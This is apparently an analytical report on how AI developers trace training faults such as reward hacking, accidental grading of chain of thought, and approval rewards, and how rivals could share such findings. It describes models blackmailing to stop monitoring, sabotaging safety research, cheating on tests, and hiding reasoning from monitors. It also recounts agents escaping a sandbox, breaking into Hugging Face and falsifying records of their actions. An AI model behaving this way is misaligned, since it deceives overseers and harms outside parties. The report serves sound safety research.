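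To validate the measure, the researchers applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat. The version trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They then tested copies of o3 saved during RL and found that the gap tended to grow as training went on. In two tests of honesty, the behaviour of a copy from late in training depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while an early copy's behaviour depended on this much less.

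This is better evidence for Transluce's suspicion than transcripts can provide, because it shows that changing the model's beliefs about reward changed its honesty. It doesn't show which of o3's rewards or environments made the model so responsive to graders. A large gap also doesn't prove that a developer trained its model on faulty tasks, since even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points. The method requires fine-tuning the model, which outsiders can do if the weights are open. To fine-tune the saved copies of o3, they would need OpenAI's cooperation, which Apollo had.

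### Reproducing a failure on another model

Researchers who can't see a company's records can train their own models with and without the suspected ingredient. This is an ablation, though on a different model from the one they want to explain.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a result that others could try to reproduce this way, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Anthropic told models about loopholes in coding environments, through prompts or invented documents, and trained them in those environments. The models learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in settings unrelated to cheating on code, for example by cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety research. The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated,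 but the broader misbehaviour didn't follow.

Outsiders don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's environments, so they can't rerun the experiment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the 103 programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench. The model could pass the incorrect tests by ending the program before they ran or by hard-coding the expected results. As in Anthropic's study, the prompt included hints about these tricks.

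Jose and Stastny then measured misbehaviour outside coding. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another it could frame a human trader for breaking the law so that the firm would expand its use of AI trading. An automated auditor scored eight kinds of misconduct in simulated conversations. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept the scores close to those of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny also trained models on the same puzzles with the loopholes closed, so they have good evidence that the cheating caused the wider misbehaviour in *their* pipeline.

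The effect has been inconsistent in other open models, however, and Jose and Stastny note that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, and the model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. An internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona did become more active, so the test may have missed a weaker effect. The difference could be partly because GPT-4o was trained to imitate examples of cheating, whereas the Llama model discovered cheating during RL and was rewarded for it.

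The starting model matters too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes similar fine-tuning on two families of open models, followed by tests with loopholes that the models had not seen in training. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models cheated more whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models cheated more only when explicitly asked. A researcher who had tried only Qwen might have concluded that this training was fairly harmless, so one failed reproduction is not enough to rule out a training ingredient as a cause.

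Reproduction can also reveal that a supposed safeguard makes things worse. Before the RL, Jose and Stastny trained some of their models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They hoped this would work like inoculation prompting. The models seemed to accept the idea and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, they scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. There were only nine runs, though a separation this clean would occur by chance once in 126 times. If B relied on documents like these as an offsetting signal, its records would list them as a safeguard, and B would need an experiment to find out that they were doing harm.

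Finally, the same failure can have different causes in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and Khan used an environment that records separately whether a model passed the tests and whether its mathematics was correct. They found that a model could learn to cheat during supervised fine-tuning if as little as 1% of its training examples, which another model had generated, contained cheating. The habit resurfaced during later RL, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task. An outsider who noticed the cheating after RL would naturally suspect the RL environments. Closing their loopholes might well help, but the habit would have entered the model through distillation.

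### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Outsiders can read an unusually detailed study by Meta of a reward based on user approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Meta first trained a reward model on a million past messages to predict which ones would get a heart. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward, with the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta tested all three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each.

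| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on heart reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Even so, the reward made the model more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. The model also started saying goodbye too early, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and past messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, which Meta did not see in the moderate version. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

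Meta's heart predictor had faults that may be relevant to the GPT-4o update. It was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Meta's study gives some independent support to OpenAI's earlier claim that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Meta's experiment doesn't reproduce the April 2025 failure, though. Meta measured tone, helpfulness and safety, and a model can be cheerful without agreeing with users who are wrong. A heart may also mean something different from a thumbs-up. Meta paired each of its three rewards with a separate set of prompts, instead of adding up several scores for every answer as in the shop example. OpenAI has not disclosed how it combined its signals, so outsiders can't tell which of Meta's versions, if any, its update most resembled.

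### Whether the closed model had the same dose

These experiments show that an ingredient *can* produce a failure, but not that the developer of a closed model used enough of it to do so. The reward-hacking studies show how important the amount is. Jose and Stastny's cheating models were exploiting the tests nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across its environments in the part of o3's training it examined. It also ran some of the evaluations from Anthropic's study on the model and found no misaligned behaviour.

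Someone who knew only the Llama result, and that o3 had learned to code through RL, might have predicted otherwise. That prediction would have been wrong, and the low rate of successful cheating is a likely reason, although o3 also differs from Llama in size and in nearly everything else about its training. Outsiders know about the rate only because OpenAI chose to describe it, and OpenAI said only that it was "very low".

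It is just as hard to infer from a model's behaviour how much weight a training signal was given. Suppose an outsider finds that a rival company's assistant says "bye" in 2% of its answers. In Meta's experiment, a weight of 0.1 on heart reactions produced that rate. But the rival could have used twice that weight with a reward model that favoured farewells less strongly, or it could have used no approval reward and trained on example conversations that ended politely. Testing more prompts would measure the rate more precisely but wouldn't help decide between these explanations.

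A reproduction is more useful to someone who has the missing records. A developer who read Jose and Stastny, for instance, would know to look up how often its own model exploited the tests during training.

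## Checking one developer's pipeline for another developer's fault

Another company's report is most useful to a developer when it describes something the developer can check in its own records. The best public example is a fault that Anthropic and OpenAI each reported in the spring of 2026. During reinforcement learning, some of their graders had accidentally seen the model's chain of thought. Both companies found this in their own records, so nobody had to infer it from the models' behavior.

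Developers want to read a model's reasoning for signs that it plans to misbehave, and this works best if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that RL normally teaches a model that it won't be penalized for anything in its reasoning. A grader that reads the reasoning can change this by penalizing what the model writes there.

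Suppose a coding task is too hard for a model, so it writes in its reasoning that it will return the values the tests expect, and then does so. A grader that sees only the code may give full marks, while one that also sees the reasoning marks the attempt down. The model can then avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If it learns to cheat without writing about it, the developer is worse off than before, because the reasoning no longer shows the cheating.

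### What the two companies found

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that a technical error in some RL environments let the code that calculates the reward see the chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of RL episodes (attempts at a task), all of them in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics environments. Anthropic removed some text from this part of the public version to protect its intellectual property.

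The same error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's report gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview, though Redwood Research later applied it to all three.

Anthropic had run into similar problems before. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought) describes a separate error that let graders see the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

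OpenAI published its own account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, in May. It had built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically, and a scan of past training runs found the fault in several GPT-5 series models, though not in GPT-5.5. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Redwood credits the discovery to the new system and does not say that Anthropic's report prompted the scan, so the case does not show that a rival's disclosure led OpenAI to check its own pipeline.

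A scan of the records showed that outsiders had guessed wrong about OpenAI, though their guess was reasonable given how its models behaved. In its earlier post about Anthropic, Redwood Research had applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its chains of thought out of training, and noted that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. The examples came from o3, an older model than the ones in which OpenAI found the fault.

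### Why a rival can look this up

A developer can check whether a grader saw the chain of thought by reading the data sent to the grader, without knowing anything about another company's reward weights, data mix or model. This works even if the grader is another company's model, because the developer knows what text it sends.

Redwood Research suggests two ways to check. The simpler one is to read a random sample of grader inputs. Redwood thinks 100 samples would probably have revealed Anthropic's 8% error, provided the person reading them knew the reasoning should not be there. The table shows how well this would work for each reported share, assuming the reader never overlooks an exposed sample.

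| Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples all miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 99% | About 30,000 |

Reading samples is enough to find a common fault, but to find a rare one the developer needs an automated scan or a better way of choosing samples. If the error is in an environment's code, as it was at Anthropic, it makes sense to take a few inputs from every environment, so that the large environments don't dominate the sample. Redwood also suggests looking more closely at the parts of training that influence the model most, such as the end.

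The other check is to change the chain of thought, leave the rest of the attempt as it was, and score the attempt again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the score. This check takes more work but also gives some idea of how much scores depend on the grader seeing the reasoning.

Redwood guesses that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of weeks. These estimates are rough, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. Even so, the check seems to take far less work than retraining a model.

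A developer has to look for this fault specifically. Anthropic already inspected its environments before training for reward hacks and for prompts that didn't match their rewards. It found and fixed numerous problems but missed the exposed reasoning. A rival's report can help a great deal because engineers can learn from it what to add to their checks.

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure, that several changes together weakened its primary reward signal, gives developer B much less to check in its own records. B may combine five reward signals and call none of them primary. Even if one seems to fit, B doesn't know how much weaker OpenAI's signal became from one version of its pipeline to the next. Two engineers at B could read the same complete records and disagree about whether their company has the problem, though they should agree about whether a grader received the chain of thought.

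Even whether a grader scored the model's reasoning can be unclear. Redwood's post about Anthropic includes one author's guess that Claude models sometimes think in the answer itself and don't strongly separate the two. A grader that sees only the answer would then be scoring some of the model's thinking. The author suspects that this has put more pressure on Claude's reasoning than the accidental exposures did. B's model could therefore have learned to tidy up its reasoning even if B's scan correctly found that no grader received the chain of thought.

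### A shared ingredient without a known failure

This case is unusual because both pipelines are known to have contained the ingredient, which is normally hard to establish. But the first of the four claims that make up a shared cause, that the ingredient caused a failure at A, has not been established. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it considers it plausible that the model got somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without writing its thoughts down.

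In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without giving it away. Among attempts with long chains of thought, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats this as a modest gain in the ability to control what the reasoning contains. The result is weak evidence that the exposed graders did harm, because Mythos Preview is much more capable overall and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had been trained with the same error.

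The two published shares also don't show which company's training put more pressure on its models' reasoning. Anthropic's 8% is more than five times OpenAI's 1.5%, but both figures measure how often a grader could see the reasoning, not how much the reasoning changed the score. If the grader is a program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, the score doesn't depend on the reasoning. A preference model, which judges the attempt more generally, might give a lower score for an admission of cheating. Anthropic says that preference models saw the reasoning "in some cases", without saying how many. If only one in ten of the exposed episodes had a grader whose score could be affected by the reasoning, Anthropic's figure would fall to 0.8%, and OpenAI's would need the same kind of adjustment before the two could be compared.

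How much this matters to each developer depends on its safety case. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on being able to monitor the chain of thought. A developer whose safety case does rely on it should reopen the case as soon as a scan finds the fault, without waiting to learn whether the fault did damage.

### OpenAI's evidence that the effect was small

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading probably did not substantially affect how well people can monitor its models through the models' reasoning. It gave Redwood Research an early draft of its post, and Redwood published a review that separates two lines of evidence.

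First, OpenAI compared the scores of graders that saw the chain of thought with those of graders that didn't. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access to it and had slightly different prompts. So seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference.

The second concerns the models. OpenAI's monitorability score combines several kinds of test of how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. For example, a researcher might add a hint to a question and check whether, when the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning mentions it. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the score unaffected. That repeat is close to the ablation missing from OpenAI's published accounts of the sycophancy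 and goblin problems.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. The evidence counts against a large effect, but much less against a small effect on something rare, which the score might miss.

Redwood gives the example of a model that mentions a hidden goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes. The grader gives those episodes a lower score and scores all the others normally. During training, the model stops mentioning the goal but keeps it. The monitorability score stays the same because nothing else about the reasoning changes. Redwood estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed such goals or other worrying thoughts. Even then, it expects that the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The main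 loss would be evidence about the model's goals.

OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. They may well have good ones. For instance, if people or automated monitors had read enough episodes, they would probably have noticed such goals stated in a model's output once in a thousand attempts.

### The number that OpenAI did not publish

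A small effect on each episode can add up over many episodes, so the fault's total effect depends on how much training it could have influenced. Redwood calls the huge scale of RL the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post. It says OpenAI left this out because it is commercially sensitive, so Redwood had to guess at the scale.

Suppose two graders that can't see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because of differences in their prompts. An additional 1% of disagreement, caused by seeing the reasoning, could then go unnoticed in OpenAI's comparison. Redwood combines that 1% with the 1.5% of episodes that the affected grader scored and a guess of ten trillion tokens for the whole RL run:

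1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion tokens

So up to 1.5 billion tokens of training could have pushed the model to change its reasoning without showing up in the comparison of graders. This is meant as a cautious upper estimate, which assumes that every such disagreement moves the score from the highest value to the lowest and that the 1.5% applies to the entire run. Redwood could not tell from the post whether it does.

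The hidden-goal scenario needs a smaller fraction because it involves only 0.1% of the affected episodes. Redwood's review gives 1.5% × 0.1% as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is the correct product for the other calculation, 1.5% × 1%. The correct product here is 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, or 15 in a million. Out of ten trillion tokens, that is 150 million.

The table repeats both calculations for other sizes of run. Only the middle column uses Redwood's guess.

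| Fraction of affected episodes in which the reasoning changes the score | 1 trillion tokens in total | 10 trillion | 100 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 150 million | 1.5 billion | 15 billion |
| 0.1% | 15 million | 150 million | 1.5 billion |

The result is proportional to a number that only OpenAI knows, so an outsider can't use it to set a firm limit on the dose. The outsider would also need to know how much of this pressure it takes to change a model's reasoning. Redwood thinks that even after scaling the run down by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the remainder may exceed the amount of RL used in almost any published research on that question. The misprint doesn't affect that argument for the 1% case. For the hidden goal, the remainder is ten times smaller, and Redwood doesn't say whether the comparison would still hold.

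OpenAI partly got around its own secrecy by reporting a comparison that readers can use without knowing the totals. It ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and reported that all but one involved more affected samples than any released model. The experiments did not change the properties OpenAI examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and Redwood found this compelling for properties of that kind. But a model might learn to leave out a rare remark much sooner than it learns to sound more confident, so Redwood asked for experiments on rare remarks too.

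Redwood also asked for a more direct measure of the dose. This is the average difference in reward between graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the usual spread of rewards during training. If rewards typically vary by 0.2 and access to the reasoning shifts them by 0.002, the ratio is 0.01. Anthropic could calculate the same ratio for its own graders. The two companies could then compare how strongly the fault influenced the reward, though they would still need to measure how much training it affected.

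How convincing the evidence is depends on how far one trusts OpenAI. Before publishing the post, OpenAI added information that answered Redwood's most important questions. Redwood found the resulting post very reasonable if one assumes the best about what remains undisclosed, but "absolutely not convincing" if one assumes OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure readers.

A clean scan doesn't show that a model's reasoning is trustworthy. As with the goblin habit, a later model could inherit tidied-up reasoning through fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs, even if its own graders never saw a chain of thought. Anthropic describes this route in its own pipeline. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from even earlier ones, and some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Training only on a model's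 answers can also change how it reasons. Redwood thinks either of these effects could plausibly matter more than the small share of accidental grading at OpenAI.

### What rivals share through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the fault publicly. They also have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry nonprofit whose other members are Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information: vulnerabilities and flaws that could compromise a model, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

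A training fault could fit the first category, which covers weaknesses. A grader that teaches a model to hide its intentions, for example, is a weakness that may compromise safety. But the examples given are jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), adversarial inputs and data poisoning, which all involve an attacker. The agreement is also meant for risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. A reward that makes a chatbot flatter its users would be hard to include.

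The rules on how members may use the information are looser. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use it to improve "safety-specific model development practices", for example by generating fine-tuning data that addresses a known gap. If A told B through the Forum that its graders had seen the chain of thought, B could presumably use that to repair its own training. The Forum also argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses and early warning signs better than formal incident reports do. Accidental grading of the chain of thought, with no known harm, is one such sign.

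As far as the public knows, members of the Frontier Model Forum have mostly shared information about attacks and misuse. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It doesn't mention reward signals, data mixes or RL environments. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that three members were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors extracting outputs from their models. This is also distillation, but the companies were discussing how to prevent it, not which faults the copied text might pass on to other models.

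Members may be sharing more in private. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that very few details about how the exchange works were public. The safest conclusion is that the agreement could cover some training faults, but there is no public sign that members have used it to share information about them. Developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek and xAI, would not receive this information, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

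### The joint evaluation of August 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic have also run their internal safety tests on each other's publicly released models and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's tests, reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covered sycophancy, self-preservation, whistleblowing, support for human misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. Anthropic ran them in simulated settings with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off.

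This exchange provided evidence about behaviour, not training details. It was still useful because a rival may have tests that the model's own developer never thought of. For example, a rival's sycophancy test might have caught the GPT-4o update. But if Anthropic had found that an OpenAI model flattered people, it could not have identified the responsible reward any better than other outsiders could. A behavioural test also would not reliably show whether a grader had seen the chain of thought, since OpenAI's own monitorability score barely changed.

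Felstead (2026) conjectures in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the companies may have kept to released models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. Access to unreleased models would have let each company find problems earlier, but it would not by itself have revealed anything about rewards or data.

### How far competition law stands in the way

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, including agreements between rivals. Courts automatically condemn the plainest violations, such as price fixing, and judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. In December 2024 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements as unlikely to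 cause legal problems. The two agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Legal uncertainty seems to discourage researchers from collaborating with rival developers. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let technical staff contact their counterparts at rivals about security problems. Employees of some leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. Because they say this off the record, it is hard to check how often lawyers have blocked an exchange, or whether the company would otherwise have agreed to it.

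Information about cybersecurity has more protection. A 2015 law exempts the sharing of cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust liability, and the agencies had already said in 2014 that cooperation on cybersecurity was unlikely to break the law. But FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the agencies' statement made an exception for information that could reveal business details or affect prices. A cautious lawyer would probably not rely on either the 2015 law or the statement, because a faulty reward signal is not obviously a cyber threat and its design is certainly a business detail.

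The legal risk should depend a good deal on what A tells B. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, proposes that the agencies presume an exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough, and is suitably aggregated. The current weights of A's reward signals would meet none of these conditions. A message that some graders in a finished training run saw the chain of thought has little strategic value and concerns the past. The Forum could aggregate it by telling members that two of them had found the fault, without naming them. That would be enough for B to start a scan for this kind of fault, but for one like GPT-4o's, B would need the details that are hardest to share.

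Competition law is also a poor explanation for what companies leave out of their own publications. The Sherman Act applies to agreements, and a company that decides alone to describe its mistake, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did, has not made an agreement with a rival. Redwood attributed OpenAI's decision not to disclose the scale of its RL to commercial sensitivity, which new antitrust guidance would not remove.

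The legal risk is greater if rivals also agree on how to respond to a fault. Suppose A and B both find that their graders have damaged their models' reasoning, and each decides to retrain. If they also promise each other to hold back their next models until both have finished, a court could see the promise as a restriction of output, a standard example of an unlawful agreement. Felstead wants Congress to allow narrow exceptions for safety, and points out that companies can already ask the Department of Justice to review a specific proposal in advance. A could tell B what to look for in its grader inputs without making any such promise.

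## What investigators with confidential access could determine

An outside investigator could, in principle, compare A's training with B's without either company showing its records to the other. During 2026 several developers gave outsiders access to unpublished material, and METR did much of the investigating. To trace a failure to a shared method, these investigators would have had to see training records, compare one developer's with another's, and publish enough for B to act on.

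### Four developers in one assessment

METR gathered the 44 incidents discussed earlier for its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The report assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' defences.

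According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. METR's list of what it received doesn't include reward signals, data mixes or RL environments. METR could still answer much of its question, since one can study whether an agent might attempt something harmful without knowing what in its training made it willing.

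METR held private information about four rival companies, so it was better placed to compare developers than almost anyone. It wrote a confidential report for each company and then a public report, in which it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety". The companies decided which non-public facts about them METR could disclose, and could have those facts redacted or anonymised. A company could also withdraw unannounced before approving anything, so readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and dropped out.

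The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR marked a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. That standard suits a report on rogue deployments but could leave out information that B needs. For example, if two of the companies had bought the same faulty environment, METR might reasonably have judged the purchase irrelevant to whether agents could go rogue in March.

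### A high cheating rate without a known cause

In June 2026 METR evaluated a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same agent software, though it didn't publish the rate as a percentage. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

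The model cheated often enough to spoil METR's main measurement, an estimate of the model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
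| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Someone comparing two developers' models would have to detect cheating equally well in both and score it the same way. Otherwise, a difference in their results could come from the scoring.

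OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a setup guide for its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. This access let METR see how the model cheated but not what had taught it to cheat. METR also cautions that its prompts and task wording may have affected how often the model cheated, as prompts and wording did on ImpossibleBench.

METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The same doubt applies when comparing rival companies. If B's model cheats half as often as A's, B may have closed the loopholes in its graders, or its training may have penalised only the cheating that the graders caught. METR writes that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish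 whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood their review to be a check for trade secrets and did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

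### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. They coordinated through a message board they had improvised and mostly looked for ways to fool the program that scored their test.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate, and they spent six days on its premises. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they could examine as July 7 to July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give it as June 26 to July 13, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from July 7 or later.

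The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered the models involved; the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration; and whether the test had contributed. The scope explicitly excluded how the behaviour arose during training and whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern.

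The investigators' two main datasets contained no training runs, and they don't report seeing reward scores or training environments. They did learn something about the training of the internal research model that made up about 95% of the agents, since OpenAI redacted "some context about how this model was trained and used" from their report to protect its intellectual property.

One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the board, but the investigators could not pursue this. They also noticed that the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned in RL that they did not need to hide their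 reasoning from graders, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but add that the agents could also have got the idea from the paper describing the test. Records of what the graders received in training would help to decide between these explanations.

The investigators couldn't run the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and, by its own account, barred its own researchers from using it. They therefore couldn't rerun the incident with one condition changed. They also had so much text to read that they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. They found several errors in its work and say they can't rule out that it lied to them.

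### OpenAI's account of the training

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident the same day. Unlike the outside investigators, OpenAI examined the RL runs behind the models. It reviewed the reasoning and outputs from past training, using AI methods that could search millions of attempts, and found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In another, the agent lacked a tool it needed to finish the job, so it broke out of its intended permissions and was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during one training run. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common as before, but more serious cases, such as sharing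 data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

The main model had also trained while agents could already reach an improvised message board and the open internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. B can therefore search its own training outputs for attempts that left the intended environment and look up what reward they received, even without OpenAI's reward weights.

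OpenAI's claim that reward caused the increase is plausible, but its evidence is incomplete. OpenAI gives examples of rewarded misconduct and shows that the rate rose, and we would expect reinforcement learning to make rewarded behavior more common. But the published chart of probing covers only "some part" of one run, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the mix of tasks stayed the same.

A change in the mix of training tasks could raise the overall rate of probing even if the model stayed the same. Suppose a model probes its surroundings in 10% of attempts at broken tasks and 1% of attempts at working ones. If broken tasks grow from 5% to 20% of the mix, the overall rate rises from 1.45% to 2.8%. OpenAI could test for this by giving saved copies of the model the same set of tasks. It could also compare the rewards of attempts that probed with those of attempts at the same task that didn't, as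 it did for goblins. It doesn't report either comparison or any retraining with the loopholes closed.

The test itself contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The benchmark's creators think that between 30% and 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is more than the 22% OpenAI found unsolved. The gap may exist because models solved some of the tasks by cheating. As the outside investigators understood it, OpenAI's scoring didn't check which route a model had taken.

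OpenAI also found that its production software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer in the same test. This shows that a safeguard outside training can suppress a learned behavior. OpenAI doesn't say which model it used.

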